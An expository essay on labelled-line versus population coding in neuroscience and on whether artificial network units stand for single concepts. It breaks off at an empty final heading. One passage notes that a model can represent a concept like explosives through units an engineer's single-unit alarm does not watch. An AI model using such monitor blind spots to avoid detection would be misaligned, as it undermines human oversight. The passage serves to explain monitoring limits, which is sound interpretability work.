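# Labelled lines, population codes, and whether network units map to single concepts

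## What it means for a unit to stand for one concept

A neural code is the relation between events in the world and the activity of nerve cells. Neuroscience has two classic accounts of it. In a labelled line, one nerve pathway always signals one thing, such as pain or light at a certain spot on the retina, whatever caused the activity. In a population code, many neurons that respond to broad, overlapping ranges of stimuli signal a thing jointly, so the activity of any one neuron is not enough to identify it.

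Artificial neural networks, which underlie today's image and language models, raise the same question. A network consists of many simple elements called units. Researchers have often hoped that a unit would stand for one concept, meaning a property of the input that a person can name and check, such as "dog" or "plural noun". If so, anyone could find out what a model represents by watching the right unit. Whether units stand for single concepts depends a good deal on what "stand for" means.

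### Units, layers and directions

A neuron signals mostly with brief electrical pulses of nearly uniform size. Experimenters count the pulses and report a firing rate in pulses per second. In the simplest case, the rate rises with the strength of the stimulus, as when a louder sound makes auditory nerve fibres fire faster.

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set by training, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. When a layer applies the nonlinear function to each unit separately, researchers also call the units neurons.

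A layer of n units therefore turns each input into a list of n numbers, a₁ to aₙ. This list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Each direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ. For the direction along a unit's own axis, that unit's weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A concept may line up with a direction that is not the axis of any unit.

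### Four codes in one table

The table gives invented activations of sixteen units for four pictures. Each cell lists the units of its row in order.

| Units | Dog | Cat | Horse | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local code: units 1–4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Sparse code: units 5–12 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
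| Population code: units 13–15 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Labelled line: unit 16, whose only connection runs to the response "dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a local code, each item has its own unit or its own set of identical units. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, compare it to a keyboard on which each key types one character. Such a code is easy to read, a network can attach a response to an item in a single trial, and several items can be present at once without confusion. However, its capacity is limited, since N on-off units can distinguish at most N items. What the network learns about dogs also doesn't carry over to cats, because the two share no units.

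A sparse code activates only a small fraction of its units for any one input, but different items can share units. Eight units with two active at a time have 28 possible patterns, compared with 8 for a local code and 256 if any on-off pattern is allowed. Real sparse codes use far more units and activate a smaller fraction of them. In the table, the three animals share unit 5, so if training on dogs links a response to unit 5, that response extends to cats and horses. Unit 5 stands for "animal" but not for "dog", so whether it stands for one concept depends on which concepts we consider.

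Units 13 to 15 form a population code. None of them alone picks out the dog, because unit 13 responds more to the horse than to the dog, unit 14 more to the cat and unit 15 more to the car. But the sum of units 13 and 14 is a direction in activation space that does pick out the dog, with a value of 1.6 for the dog and at most 1.2 for anything else.

Sparseness, which concerns how many units respond to one input, is easy to confuse with selectivity, which concerns how many inputs one unit responds to. Foldiak and Endres give the example of units that always respond in unison. Each unit could be highly selective, but the population's response would not be sparse, because any input that activated one unit would activate them all.

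### A label lies in the wiring

Unit 16 has the same activations as unit 1. It is a labelled line only because of its connection, which no table of responses could show. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, likewise defines a labelled line as a neuron whose specificity comes from its connections rather than its pattern of firing. Pain is the usual example. Activating a pain receptor causes pain, whatever set the receptor off, and Singh (2024), in *General Principles of Sensory Systems*, adds that people with a mutation that disables the sodium channels of those receptors cannot feel pain.

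The German physiologist Johannes Müller gave the idea its classic form in a handbook of the 1830s, as the doctrine of "specific nerve energies". According to Isaac (2019), in *Realism without tears I*, the doctrine is based on two sets of observations. The same cause gives different sensations in different senses. An electric current, for example, produces a flash in the eye and a ringing in the ear. Different causes can also give the same kind of sensation in one sense, as when pressure on the eyeball produces colours, just as light does. Müller concluded that people are directly aware of the state of their nerves, and only indirectly of outside objects. The doctrine left open whether the nerve itself or its destination in the brain determines the quality of the sensation, although Müller's own cases, including a patient who had visions after an eye was removed, point to the brain.

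The psychologist J. W. Bridges disputed the second set of observations in 1912, objecting that people can always tell the odd sensations from the ordinary ones. The taste of a battery, for example, is not much like the taste of food. Isaac answers that people are sometimes fooled, and that they describe both kinds of sensation with the same words, calling the colour they see when the eye is pressed "purple" just as they would a purple light.

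Selectivity describes what makes a cell respond, whereas a labelled line is defined by what the cell's response means to whatever receives it. An optic nerve fibre, for example, fires under pressure as well as under light, but its activity still signals light to the brain.

In the opposite case, a unit is selective but its label is misleading. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained an early artificial network to determine the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its units came to respond best to patterns of light very like those that drive certain neurons in visual cortex, which physiologists commonly took for detectors of edges or bars. The units served to compute curvature, but anyone who had recorded only their responses would have labelled them edge detectors. The result does not establish what the cortical neurons do, though it shows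 that their responses alone cannot establish it. Lehky and Sejnowski proposed that physiologists also study a neuron's "projective field", the connections it makes with later stages.

Colour vision can be described as both a labelled-line code and a population code. Gross counts Thomas Young's theory of three receptor types as the first modern labelled-line theory of vision, while Singh uses the same receptors to illustrate population coding, because each responds to a range of wavelengths. I see no conflict between the two descriptions, because the wiring preserves which type of receptor responded, and hue is determined by comparing responses across types.

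### Grandmother cells and connectionists

Müller's doctrine was about the senses. In 1890 William James described an extreme possibility for perception and thought, in which consciousness is attached to a single "pontifical" cell. Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the cell assembly, a group of neurons that excite one another because they have often been active together. The group as a whole stands for a thing, and each neuron can belong to several groups.

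The idea that single cells could stand for concepts returned in the 1960s. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands and places. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin of MIT introduced the name "grandmother cell" through a fictional story he told students. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she is seen in person or in caricature, upside down or from behind. He destroys all of these cells in the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still remembers his mother's blintzes but not who cooked them. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. The story is a better thought experiment than the name suggests, because it involves thousands of cells rather than one and because the surgeon tests their role by destroying them.

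Horace Barlow's 1972 "neuron doctrine" was more moderate. It held that perception depends on a small number of highly selective cells, which are active while a great many others are silent. Because one cell could not capture the many aspects of a percept, Barlow called these cells "cardinal" cells, after the church's cardinals, who rank below the pope and are more numerous.

Textbooks came to use the grandmother cell as a standard straw man. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, attributes much of the idea's trouble to vagueness. Nobody settled whether such a cell would respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it would also respond to her voice and the smell of her house. Disproving the idea would therefore establish little, and would not rule out local codes.

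In the 1980s the connectionists, who built artificial neural networks, took up the argument. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described the traditional choice as one between two extremes, one neuron per concept and a fully distributed "holographic" memory. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, argued that, at least within each specialised module of a larger system, each item should be represented by a pattern over many units and each unit should help represent many items.

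They argued that distributed codes help a network generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from the chimpanzee pattern, the change also applies to gorillas to the extent that the two patterns overlap. They also argued that distributed codes make it easier to add concepts. A distributed code needs only a new pattern, whereas a local code has to find a spare unit with suitable connections. Among a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million.

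Hinton and colleagues argued that units with broad response zones can represent a point more precisely than units with narrow ones. If n units each respond to anything within a zone of radius r in a k-dimensional space, the accuracy with which they jointly locate a point is proportional to n × r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit responds less selectively. With one small, separate zone per unit, accuracy grows only as the kth root of n. They also noted that the advantage of broad zones disappears when many items are present in the space at the same time, or when neighbouring items require unrelated responses.

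None of this ended the dispute. In a collection of papers by Roy, Perlovsky and Besold on how the brain represents abstract concepts, four papers argue for single cells or exclusive groups of cells, and three argue for sparse distributed codes.

### Four claims that can fail separately

Part of the reason for the stalemate is that "this unit stands for dogs" can mean several things:

1. The unit responds to dogs only.
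2. No other unit carries the concept.
3. The unit is a better axis for the concept than an arbitrary direction in the same layer.
4. The rest of the system uses the unit for that concept.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true, and each failure has a different consequence for someone monitoring a model. Suppose an engineer finds a unit in a language model that activates on text about explosives, and sets an alarm to go off whenever the unit is active.

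A single unrelated input that strongly activates the unit refutes the first claim, and the engineer will get false alarms. Confirming the claim is harder, because an untested input could always be an exception. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) mention a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston in a test with about 100 images. By one estimate, 50 to 150 other images would also have activated it. To avoid this problem, they trained small networks on artificial patterns and tested every pattern in the task. They counted a unit as selective only if its activations for a category did not overlap with its activations for everything else. Usually no more than 10% of the units in the middle layer met this criterion.

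The second claim is false for the same networks. They had ten categories to tell apart and on average about 18 units that passed the test, so at least one category had more than one unit. The average rose to 74 when training switched off 90% of the units at random at each step. More generally, the claim fails if a decoder can still recover the concept from the layer with the unit left out. An exact duplicate of the watched unit doesn't make the engineer's alarm less reliable. But if other units respond to cases the watched unit misses, the model can represent explosives without triggering the alarm.

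We can test the third claim by comparing the unit with random weighted sums of the layer's units. If the random sums pick out concepts just as cleanly, the unit is not special, and an engineer would do better to fit a weighted sum to examples than to search through units one by one. There is some reason to expect units to do better, because the nonlinear function usually acts on each unit separately, which sets the units' axes apart from all other directions. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that a network's operations single out in this way, and cites earlier studies with conflicting results. Some found units that match single concepts, while others found no alignment.

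The fourth claim is about what happens downstream. Recordings alone cannot test it, a lesson that He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) credit to neuroscience as well as to research on networks. An experimenter has to switch the unit off (ablation) or drive it artificially. If the system still handles the concept exactly as before, that counts against the claim. *Grandmother cells* (2016) applies this reasoning to brain damage. It finds no reported case of a patient who lost only the ability to recognise one highly familiar object, and cites this as evidence that grandmother cells have no causal role. The lack of such cases is stronger evidence against a single, irreplaceable cell than against a scattered set of identical cells because, as Gross points out, the loss of one or two cells from such a set might go unnoticed.

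Ablation in a model has the same weakness, because a unit whose removal changes nothing may be idle or may have a copy elsewhere. If the unit is idle, the engineer's alarm may still correctly detect text about explosives, but it will be a poor guide to what the model does next, and switching the unit off will not prevent anything.

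## Labelled lines in taste, touch, temperature and smell

Taste allows unusually direct tests of whether a nerve pathway is a labelled line. Most researchers recognise only five tastes: sweet, sour, bitter, salty and umami, the savoury taste of glutamate. Mice show whether a taste attracts them by licking or refusing it. Experimenters can change which chemicals excite a receptor cell, or which nerve fibre that cell excites, and then watch what the animal does.

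### From the tongue to the cortex

Each taste bud at the front of a mouse's tongue is a cluster of 50 to 100 cells. Some of these cells carry a receptor, made of the proteins T1R2 and T1R3, that binds sugar. Binding starts a chain of reactions that sets off an electrical pulse in the cell. The pulse opens a channel that releases ATP, a chemical messenger that excites nearby nerve fibres (Kinnamon and Finger, 2019, *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling*).

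*Neural Coding of Food Is a Multisensory, Sensorimotor Function* (Di Lorenzo, 2021) describes the rest of the route. The fibres have their cell bodies in the geniculate ganglion, a small cluster of neurons beneath the brain, and run to the nucleus of the solitary tract in the brainstem. In rodents, the signal then passes through the parabrachial nucleus, also in the brainstem, on its way to the thalamus and the gustatory cortex. In primates, it skips the parabrachial nucleus. Higher stations also send signals back to lower ones, so the system only loosely resembles a single line.

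A labelled line for sweetness would have to meet a condition at each step from receptor to cortex. The receptor cell must detect only sweet substances. The fibre must take its input only from sweet-sensing cells, which is difficult because taste cells live only 5 to 20 days while the neurons they excite persist, so each new cell has to find the right partner (Lee, Macpherson and colleagues, 2017, *Rewiring the taste system*). In the brainstem and thalamus, at least some neurons must pass on the sweet signal without mixing in others. In the cortex, activity at the end of the line must produce the sensation of sweetness, whatever caused that activity.

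Hellekant (2024), in *Neuroscience of taste*, uses two older criteria that condense these demands. First, a group of fibres must be specific enough to distinguish one taste from the others. Second, either blocking the group must abolish that taste and no other, or activating it must produce that taste.

The rival account, the across-fibre pattern theory, treats taste as a population code. Carl Pfaffmann began recording from single taste fibres of cats in the late 1930s, hoping to find the four tastes then recognised. But fibres sensitive to salt or to bitter quinine also responded to acid, and hardly any fibres responded to sugar. He concluded that the brain must read the pattern of activity across fibres. Erickson later developed the theory with recordings from rats, arguing that a fibre will respond to any taste if the stimulus is strong enough. Hellekant objects that cats were a poor choice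 because they are insensitive to sugar and their sense of taste is dominated by the amino acids in meat. This explains why so few fibres responded to sugar, but not why salt-sensitive fibres responded to acid.

### Testing the label

In 2003 a team led by Charles Zuker and Nicholas Ryba gave the sweet-sensing cells of mice a modified opioid receptor that only a synthetic drug can activate. Bradbury (2004), in *Taste Perception*, reports that the engineered mice were attracted to the drug, which normal mice ignore. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes a 2005 experiment in which mice were attracted to a bitter substance after Mueller and colleagues put a bitter receptor into their sweet-sensing cells. The cells now detected something different, but their activity still had the same effect on behaviour.

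The same laboratories also studied mice that lacked the enzyme PLCβ2 and so could not detect sweet, bitter or umami substances. When they restored the enzyme only in the bitter-sensing cells, the mice responded again to bitter substances but not to sweet or umami ones.

These results are strong evidence for a label on the receptor cell, but much weaker evidence about the fibres and the brain. Lemon and Katz (2007), in *The neural processing of taste*, argue that exciting sweet-sensing cells would make an animal perceive sweetness whether the brain uses labelled lines or reads patterns. It would activate the sweet line if the brain has one, or produce the pattern that sweet substances normally cause if the brain reads patterns. A swap at the receptor cell cannot distinguish the two theories, because everything after that cell works as usual.

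A berry protein called miraculin produces a similar swap without genetic engineering, and in this case Hellekant also recorded from the fibres. In the presence of acid, miraculin activates the sweet receptor, so a lemon tastes to people like a sweet orange. In marmosets given miraculin, acids excited the sweet-sensitive fibres almost as much as known sweeteners did, while the response of the sour-sensitive fibres did not change. The monkeys also drank more than twice as much of the sour solutions as before. The change in one group of fibres was enough to change what the animals did, though a pattern theorist could reply that adding activity in the sweet fibres changes the overall pattern too.

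Lee and colleagues, who also worked with Zuker and Ryba, changed the connections between taste cells and fibres. Bitter-sensing cells produce a guidance molecule, SEMA3A, at over 100 times the level of other taste cells, and the researchers suspected that it guides bitter fibres to those cells. In normal mice, over 90% of ganglion neurons responded to only one taste. When the researchers removed SEMA3A from the bitter-sensing cells, nearly half of the neurons that responded to bitter also responded to another taste. When they instead made sweet-sensing cells produce SEMA3A, the share of neurons responding to both bitter and sweet rose about sevenfold, to over 20% of the 270 cells recorded in six mice.

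They then combined the two changes, so that sweet-sensing cells had the signal and bitter-sensing cells had no working version of it. Among neurons that responded to bitter substances, 70% also responded to other tastes, compared with 9% in normal mice. In a drinking test, these mice failed to distinguish a moderate concentration of quinine from water. The experiments prove that specific molecules keep the connections in order, which labelled lines require but an across-fibre code could work without. The Zuker Lab describes the rewiring work as proof that taste has labelled lines at the periphery. This slightly overstates the result, because the loss of bitter avoidance fits either theory. Crossed connections would weaken a bitter line and would also make the pattern for quinine more like the pattern for sugar.

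Wu, Dvoryanchikov and colleagues (2015), in *Breadth of tuning in taste afferent neurons varies with stimulus strength*, cite an experiment in people in which brief electrical pulses to a single taste bud could evoke a sweet sensation. Changing the rate of the pulses did not change the taste. Müller's doctrine predicts this result, which Wu and colleagues mention even though their paper otherwise argues against labelled lines.

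*Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals* (Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiments furthest along the taste pathway, in the mouse's gustatory cortex. The neurons the researchers identified with bitter lie about two millimetres from those they identified with sweet, according to Science News' *Taste is all in your head*. The researchers gave neurons in either the sweet or the bitter field a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could switch them on. Mice could then move between two chambers, one of which triggered the laser, as *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* describes. They preferred that chamber when the laser activated the sweet field and avoided it when the laser activated the bitter field.

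Preference alone might mean only that the stimulation was pleasant or unpleasant, so Peng and colleagues trained mice to report which taste they had received. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Scientists Turn Tastes On and Off by Activating and Silencing Clusters* reports that the mice behaved the same way whether the taste came from a real substance or from the laser. But mice also like sweet tastes more than bitter ones, so their reports do not fully separate taste from liking. *The Insula and Taste Learning* suggests that the laser may also have activated neighbouring regions that deal with pleasantness or with signals from the gut.

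A laser also activates a whole patch of cortex at once. If the patch contains mostly sweet-preferring neurons mixed with others, activating it could still produce a sweet taste, and the result would not show that any single neuron has a label. Of the four claims about what a unit can stand for, Peng and colleagues have good evidence for the fourth, that the system uses the activity for that concept, though the evidence concerns a field of neurons rather than a single cell.

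### Fibres that respond to several tastes

In 2015, two groups published large recordings from the geniculate ganglion of mice and came to opposite conclusions. Both used calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. Barretto, Gillis-Smith and colleagues, in *The neural representation of taste quality at the periphery*, imaged nearly 1,000 responsive neurons and found that the vast majority responded strongly to only one taste. According to Wu and colleagues, 27% of the cells in that study responded to two or more tastes.

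Barretto and colleagues showed that some of this overlap originates in a single type of taste cell. About half of the neurons that responded to several tastes responded to both bitter and sour. These neurons might receive input from both bitter-sensing and sour-sensing cells on the tongue, or only from bitter-sensing cells that acid also excites. To find out which, the researchers silenced the sour-sensing cells. Neurons that responded only to sour substances stopped responding, but the bitter-sour neurons still responded to acid. Blocking bitter responses eliminated the bitter-sour class. The bitter-sour neurons therefore received their input from bitter-sensing cells alone, although a test of their tuning would have suggested input from both types.

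Wu and colleagues varied the strength of the taste solutions. When the solutions were weak, 28% of 101 neurons responded to several tastes. In a second sample of 155 neurons, tested with medium-strength solutions, 51% did. They also tested 61 neurons with both weak and strong solutions. Of the 41 that responded at both strengths, six kept the same tuning and 35 responded to more tastes when the solutions were stronger.

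Wu and colleagues measured breadth of tuning with an entropy score, H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Here pᵢ is the share of a neuron's total response that goes to taste i, and K is a constant that makes the maximum score 1 (K = 1.43 for five tastes and base-10 logarithms). A neuron that responds to only one taste scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. The average rose from 0.12 with the weak solutions to 0.23 with the medium-strength ones, still well below the 0.43 of a neuron that responds equally to two tastes and to nothing else.

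Kinnamon and Finger attribute the disagreement to stimulus strength, saying that Barretto and colleagues used relatively low concentrations. The concentrations in the table, given in millimoles per litre, only partly support this explanation. The table also includes a third study, Huang and Krimm's *Narrowly and Broadly Tuned Peripheral Gustatory Neurons Cooperate* (2026).

| Study | Neurons | Sucrose | Salt | Citric acid | Quinine | Share responding to several tastes |
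|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barretto and colleagues | nearly 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 27% |
| Wu and colleagues, weak | 101 | 100 | 60 | 3 | up to 0.1 | 28% |
| Wu and colleagues, middling | 155 | 300 | 250 | 10 | 0.3 | 51% |
| Huang and Krimm | 280 | 137 | 142 | 10 | 0.2 | 53% |

Barretto and colleagues used far stronger acid and quinine than the others, so weak stimuli in general cannot explain the narrow tuning they found. They also used much stronger cycloheximide, a second bitter substance used in all three studies. Only the salt column matches the results. In the two rows with 60 millimoles of salt, about 27% of neurons responded to several tastes, compared with about half in the two rows with more salt. Strong salt excites some bitter-sensing and sour-sensing cells as well as the cells that detect sodium, which could explain this pattern. But the table has only four rows, and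 Wu and colleagues found no sign that salt-sensitive neurons split into one population for weak salt and another for strong salt.

Other differences in method could matter just as much. Barretto and colleagues applied each taste for two seconds, compared with five in the other 2015 study and ten in the 2026 one. Wu and colleagues suspect that, because of the shorter exposure and a different delivery tube, too little solution reached parts of the tongue and palate, so weak secondary responses went undetected. The groups also used different strains of mice and different thresholds for counting a response. For umami, Barretto and colleagues used a potassium salt of glutamate, while the other two groups used the sodium salt, which can excite salt-sensitive neurons and distort the results unless the analysis corrects for it.

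Even if the higher figure is right and about half of the fibres respond to several tastes, the labelled-line theory could still be correct. If acid excites a bitter fibre, a strict label implies only that acid tastes slightly bitter. Saccharin begins to excite bitter-sensing cells at high concentrations, which is the usual explanation for its bitter aftertaste. A fibre that becomes active without producing its labelled taste is a bigger problem for the theory. Wu and colleagues argue that sucrose tastes sweet whether it is weak or strong, and that animals distinguish tastes better at high concentrations, where tuning is broadest.

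A defender of labelled lines can answer that a small response in the wrong line goes unnoticed beside a large response in the right one, but this would mean that the brain compares lines. Kinnamon and Finger reach a similar position by comparing taste fibres with the cones of the eye, in which brighter light of the same wavelength also excites more types of cone. On this account, each fibre has a preferred taste, and the brain identifies the taste from the relative activity of different kinds of fibre.

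Huang and Krimm's experiments with mixtures provide more direct evidence about the wiring. If each taste has an independent line, the response to a mixture should be the sum of the responses to its parts, as Barretto and colleagues had reported. Huang and Krimm instead found that neurons responded less to a mixture of sugar and acid than the sum of their responses to each alone. The shortfall was largest in neurons that responded to both. It persisted when they more than halved the sugar concentration, which makes it less likely that the neurons had reached their maximum response.

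They repeated the test in mutant mice that lack the cells that sense sweet, bitter and umami. The shortfall for sugar and acid shrank, but the shortfall for salt and acid did not. The most likely explanation is that some normal fibres receive input from both sweet-sensing and sour-sensing cells. That would be real convergence, unlike the bitter-sour overlap that Barretto and colleagues had traced to one type of receptor cell. The evidence is indirect, though, because no one traced the connections of those fibres, and the mutants could not be compared with normal littermates.

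Huang and Krimm also question whether five is the right number of labels. When they grouped neurons by their responses to five substances, they obtained five groups. With seven substances they obtained six, so the number of groups depends partly on which substances are tested. Another analysis sorted the substances into three categories: those that mice seek for calories (sugar and umami), those they avoid (acid, bitter substances and ammonium chloride), and sodium salts. The most common combination in broadly tuned neurons was sugar with umami, two tastes that rodents often confuse. Even with only three categories, 40% of the neurons responded to substances from more than one, so regrouping the tastes does not make every neuron a strict labelled line.

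The lines look more distinct in the primates that Hellekant studied. In marmosets, none of the 49 fibres from the front of the tongue or the 41 from the back responded to both sweet and bitter standards, and the fibres fell into sweet, sour and bitter groups. Some sweeteners, including acesulfame-K, also excited the bitter fibres, and the marmosets liked these sweeteners less than sugars. Most of the evidence for broad tuning comes from cats and rodents, so differences between species may explain part of the long disagreement.

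### Brainstem and cortex

Neurons further along the taste pathway tend to respond to more tastes than the fibres do. Lemon and Katz describe a group of neurons in the rat's solitary nucleus that responded best to bitter substances but just as strongly to moderately concentrated salt. If those neurons signalled "bitter", salt should taste bitter to a rat. But rats that have learned to avoid quinine do not avoid salt, and rats naturally prefer moderate salt solutions to water. This is a stronger objection to labelled lines than broad tuning alone, because the rats clearly distinguish two stimuli that produce equally strong responses in these neurons.

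However, it depends on having recorded from the right neurons. Another study did find brainstem neurons selective for bitter substances, most of which received input from the back of the tongue. *Mapping Fos-immunoreactive neurons activated by intra-oral infusion of quinine, sucrose or water* (March 2026) notes that experimenters working with anaesthetised animals usually stimulate only the front of the tongue and the palate, so they would miss most of these cells. Lemon and Katz reply that the nerve from the back of the tongue seems to serve mouth reflexes more than taste recognition. A bitter line could then exist for rejecting food without being how the animal identifies it.

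Lemon and Katz also consider how little time the brain has to recognise a taste. Rats can do it in less than a second, during which many neurons fire only a few pulses. In one set of recordings from the solitary nucleus, no single neuron's firing in the first second reliably indicated the taste, but the pattern of which neurons fired faster than others was different for each of four tastes. A decoder could use this pattern to identify the taste, although nobody has shown that the brain does so.

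Other results suggest that some brainstem cells do have specific functions. In *Satb2 neurons in the parabrachial nucleus mediate taste perception*, researchers used light to activate one genetically defined group of neurons while mice drank. The light made the mice lick more for saccharin, a sweetener, but not for quinine. The mice also preferred water paired with the light, so the cells might signal "pleasant" rather than "sweet".

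The dispute about the cortex began in 2011, when Chen and colleagues reported that different tastes activate separate fields in the mouse's gustatory cortex, forming a map. Peng and colleagues used that map to aim their lasers. Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues later found, in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, that the sweet and bitter fields send their outputs to separate areas. Others who looked for the map found overlap. Di Lorenzo cites imaging in alert mice that showed broadly tuned neurons spread widely across the gustatory cortex. *Cortical Hub for Flavor Sensation in Rodents*, a review of some 40 years of recordings, concludes that most taste neurons in the cortex of awake rodents respond to more than one taste.

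The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because a field can contain more sweet-preferring neurons than its surroundings while most of its neurons still respond to other tastes. Results also depend on when the experimenter measures activity. According to the same review, activity in the first quarter of a second reflects only that something is on the tongue, the next half-second reflects which taste it is, and later activity reflects how much the animal likes it. An experiment that averages over several seconds will mix the three, so a neuron that responds to both sugar and weak salt may look broadly tuned to taste when part of its response reflects how much the animal likes them.

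These neurons may represent liking, or the decision to drink, rather than taste. In March 2026, *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions* reported that activity in the mouse's gustatory cortex was similar for substances the animals drank avidly and different for those they avoided. Thirsty mice readily drank a weak quinine solution but refused one about 30 times as strong, even though both are bitter. An experimenter who tested only sugar and strong quinine could therefore mistake neurons that represent "drink" and "refuse" for neurons that represent "sweet" and "bitter".

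Brain scans have not found a fixed map in people either. Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct representations of basic taste qualities in human gustatory cortex*, scanned 20 people as they tasted sweet, sour, salty and bitter solutions. No spot in the insula, the part of the brain that contains the gustatory cortex, was consistently selective for one taste across people. But a computer program could distinguish all four tastes from patterns of activity across neighbouring spots, and differences in how much people liked the tastes did not explain its success. In a second experiment with a stronger scanner, spots in an individual's insula that responded to one bitter substance tended to respond to another bitter substance but not to sweet ones. Each spot in such a scan contains many neurons, so these results cannot show how a single neuron is tuned, but they suggest that if people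 have taste fields, their locations differ from person to person.

None of these studies traces the connections that give each neuron its tuning. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* (2025) treats this as the main gap in research on mammals and studies the fruit fly instead, whose brain of about 140,000 neurons researchers have already mapped connection by connection.

### Pain, itch and temperature

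Ma (2010), in *Labeled lines meet and talk*, concludes that specific circuits carry touch, pain, itch and temperature from the skin to the brain, but that a sensation often depends on interactions between these circuits. For example, scratching relieves itch, so what a person feels depends on activity in other pathways as well as in the one for itch.

Ma illustrates the interactions with a model of how people sense temperature. Several types of thin nerve fibre connect to pathways for burning pain, and one of them responds to cold as well as to heat. Something cool could therefore start a burning sensation, but in the model it normally does not, because cold also excites a faster type of fibre that suppresses the burning. Fibres that respond to warmth can in turn mask the activity of the fast cold fibres.

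In this model, each fibre type has a fixed effect on the pathways it reaches, as in a labelled line, but the sensation depends on which other types are active at the same time. Activity in the cold-sensitive burning fibres leads to pain in one combination but not in another, so someone recording only those fibres would often misjudge what the person felt.

The skin has fibres that respond to warmth, but in 2020 Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues found that mice also need cold-responsive fibres to feel it. If the warm fibres were a labelled line for warmth, losing the cold fibres should leave the sensation intact. The brain apparently needs information from both.

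### Smell, and where dedicated lines occur

Smell includes clear examples of both kinds of code. Fruit flies have a dedicated pathway for geosmin, which gives damp soil its odour and indicates harmful microbes on a fly's food. Activity in this pathway makes the fly avoid the source. Most odours, however, excite several types of receptor, and each type responds to several odours, so the combination of active receptor types identifies the odour.

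Concentration affects the two kinds of code differently. Wu and colleagues note that ordinary olfactory neurons respond to more odours as concentration rises, just as taste fibres respond to more tastes. Neurons of the vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones in mice and many other animals, keep the same tuning at every concentration. Tuning in a chemical sense therefore need not change with concentration, and stable tuning is a reasonable sign of a dedicated line, though not proof of one.

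An animal can respond to bitter tastes in much the same way each time, as it can to geosmin and pheromones. Mice have about three dozen types of bitter receptor for a great variety of potential poisons. Zuker holds that every bitter-sensing cell carries all of these receptor types, because an animal needs to know only that something is bitter, not which poison it is. Other researchers have found that different bitter-sensing cells respond to different substances, so this is unsettled. To the extent that Zuker is right, the line gains reliability by discarding detail. It can signal danger from a poison the animal has never encountered, but it cannot help the animal learn that one bitter plant is safe and another is not.

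A dedicated line also needs a way to keep its connections separate, such as the guidance molecules that Lee and colleagues found in taste buds. This is easiest near the sense organ. Further into the brain, neurons combine taste with smell, touch and the state of the body, because the animal has to decide whether to eat as well as identify what it is tasting. The best candidates for labelled lines are therefore pathways close to the receptors that carry one of a few messages, each of which requires much the same response every time. Odours generally fail to meet most of these conditions, because there are far too many of them for one line each and the right response to most of them depends on what the animal has learned.

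## How a group of broadly tuned neurons encodes a stimulus

Colour vision, like most of smell, relies on broadly tuned receptors, but it is easier to follow because it has only three types, the cones of the eye.

### Why one neuron is not enough

A cone responds best to one wavelength of light but also responds to others. Suppose it absorbs four times as large a share of the light at its preferred wavelength as at a longer one. A light of the longer wavelength that is four times as strong will then cause exactly the same response as a light of the preferred wavelength. The cone's output is a single number that depends on both wavelength and intensity, so no later stage can determine both from that cone alone.

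Comparing two types of cone removes the ambiguity. If a second type absorbs both wavelengths equally well, it catches four times as much light from the stronger source, while the first type catches the same amount from each. The ratio of the amounts caught by the two types therefore depends on wavelength and not on intensity.

The same problem arises with neurons that signal direction. A neuron's tuning curve gives its average response to each value of a stimulus, but on any one occasion the response also includes noise:

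rᵢ = fᵢ(s) + nᵢ

Here s is the stimulus, fᵢ(s) is the tuning curve of neuron i, and nᵢ is the noise, which differs each time the same stimulus appears. Some of the noise is random, and some comes from factors the experimenter does not control, such as how alert the animal is.

In a simple example, four neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each fires at an average rate of 10 + 10 cos(s − sᵢ) pulses per second, where s is the stimulus direction and sᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction. Crickets have four neurons much like these for sensing wind direction (Butts and Goldman, 2006, *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*). A stimulus at 30 degrees gives average rates of 18.7, 15, 1.3 and 5. Even without noise, the second neuron's rate alone would not distinguish 30 degrees from 150 degrees, because both give a rate of 15.

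### Decoding the group

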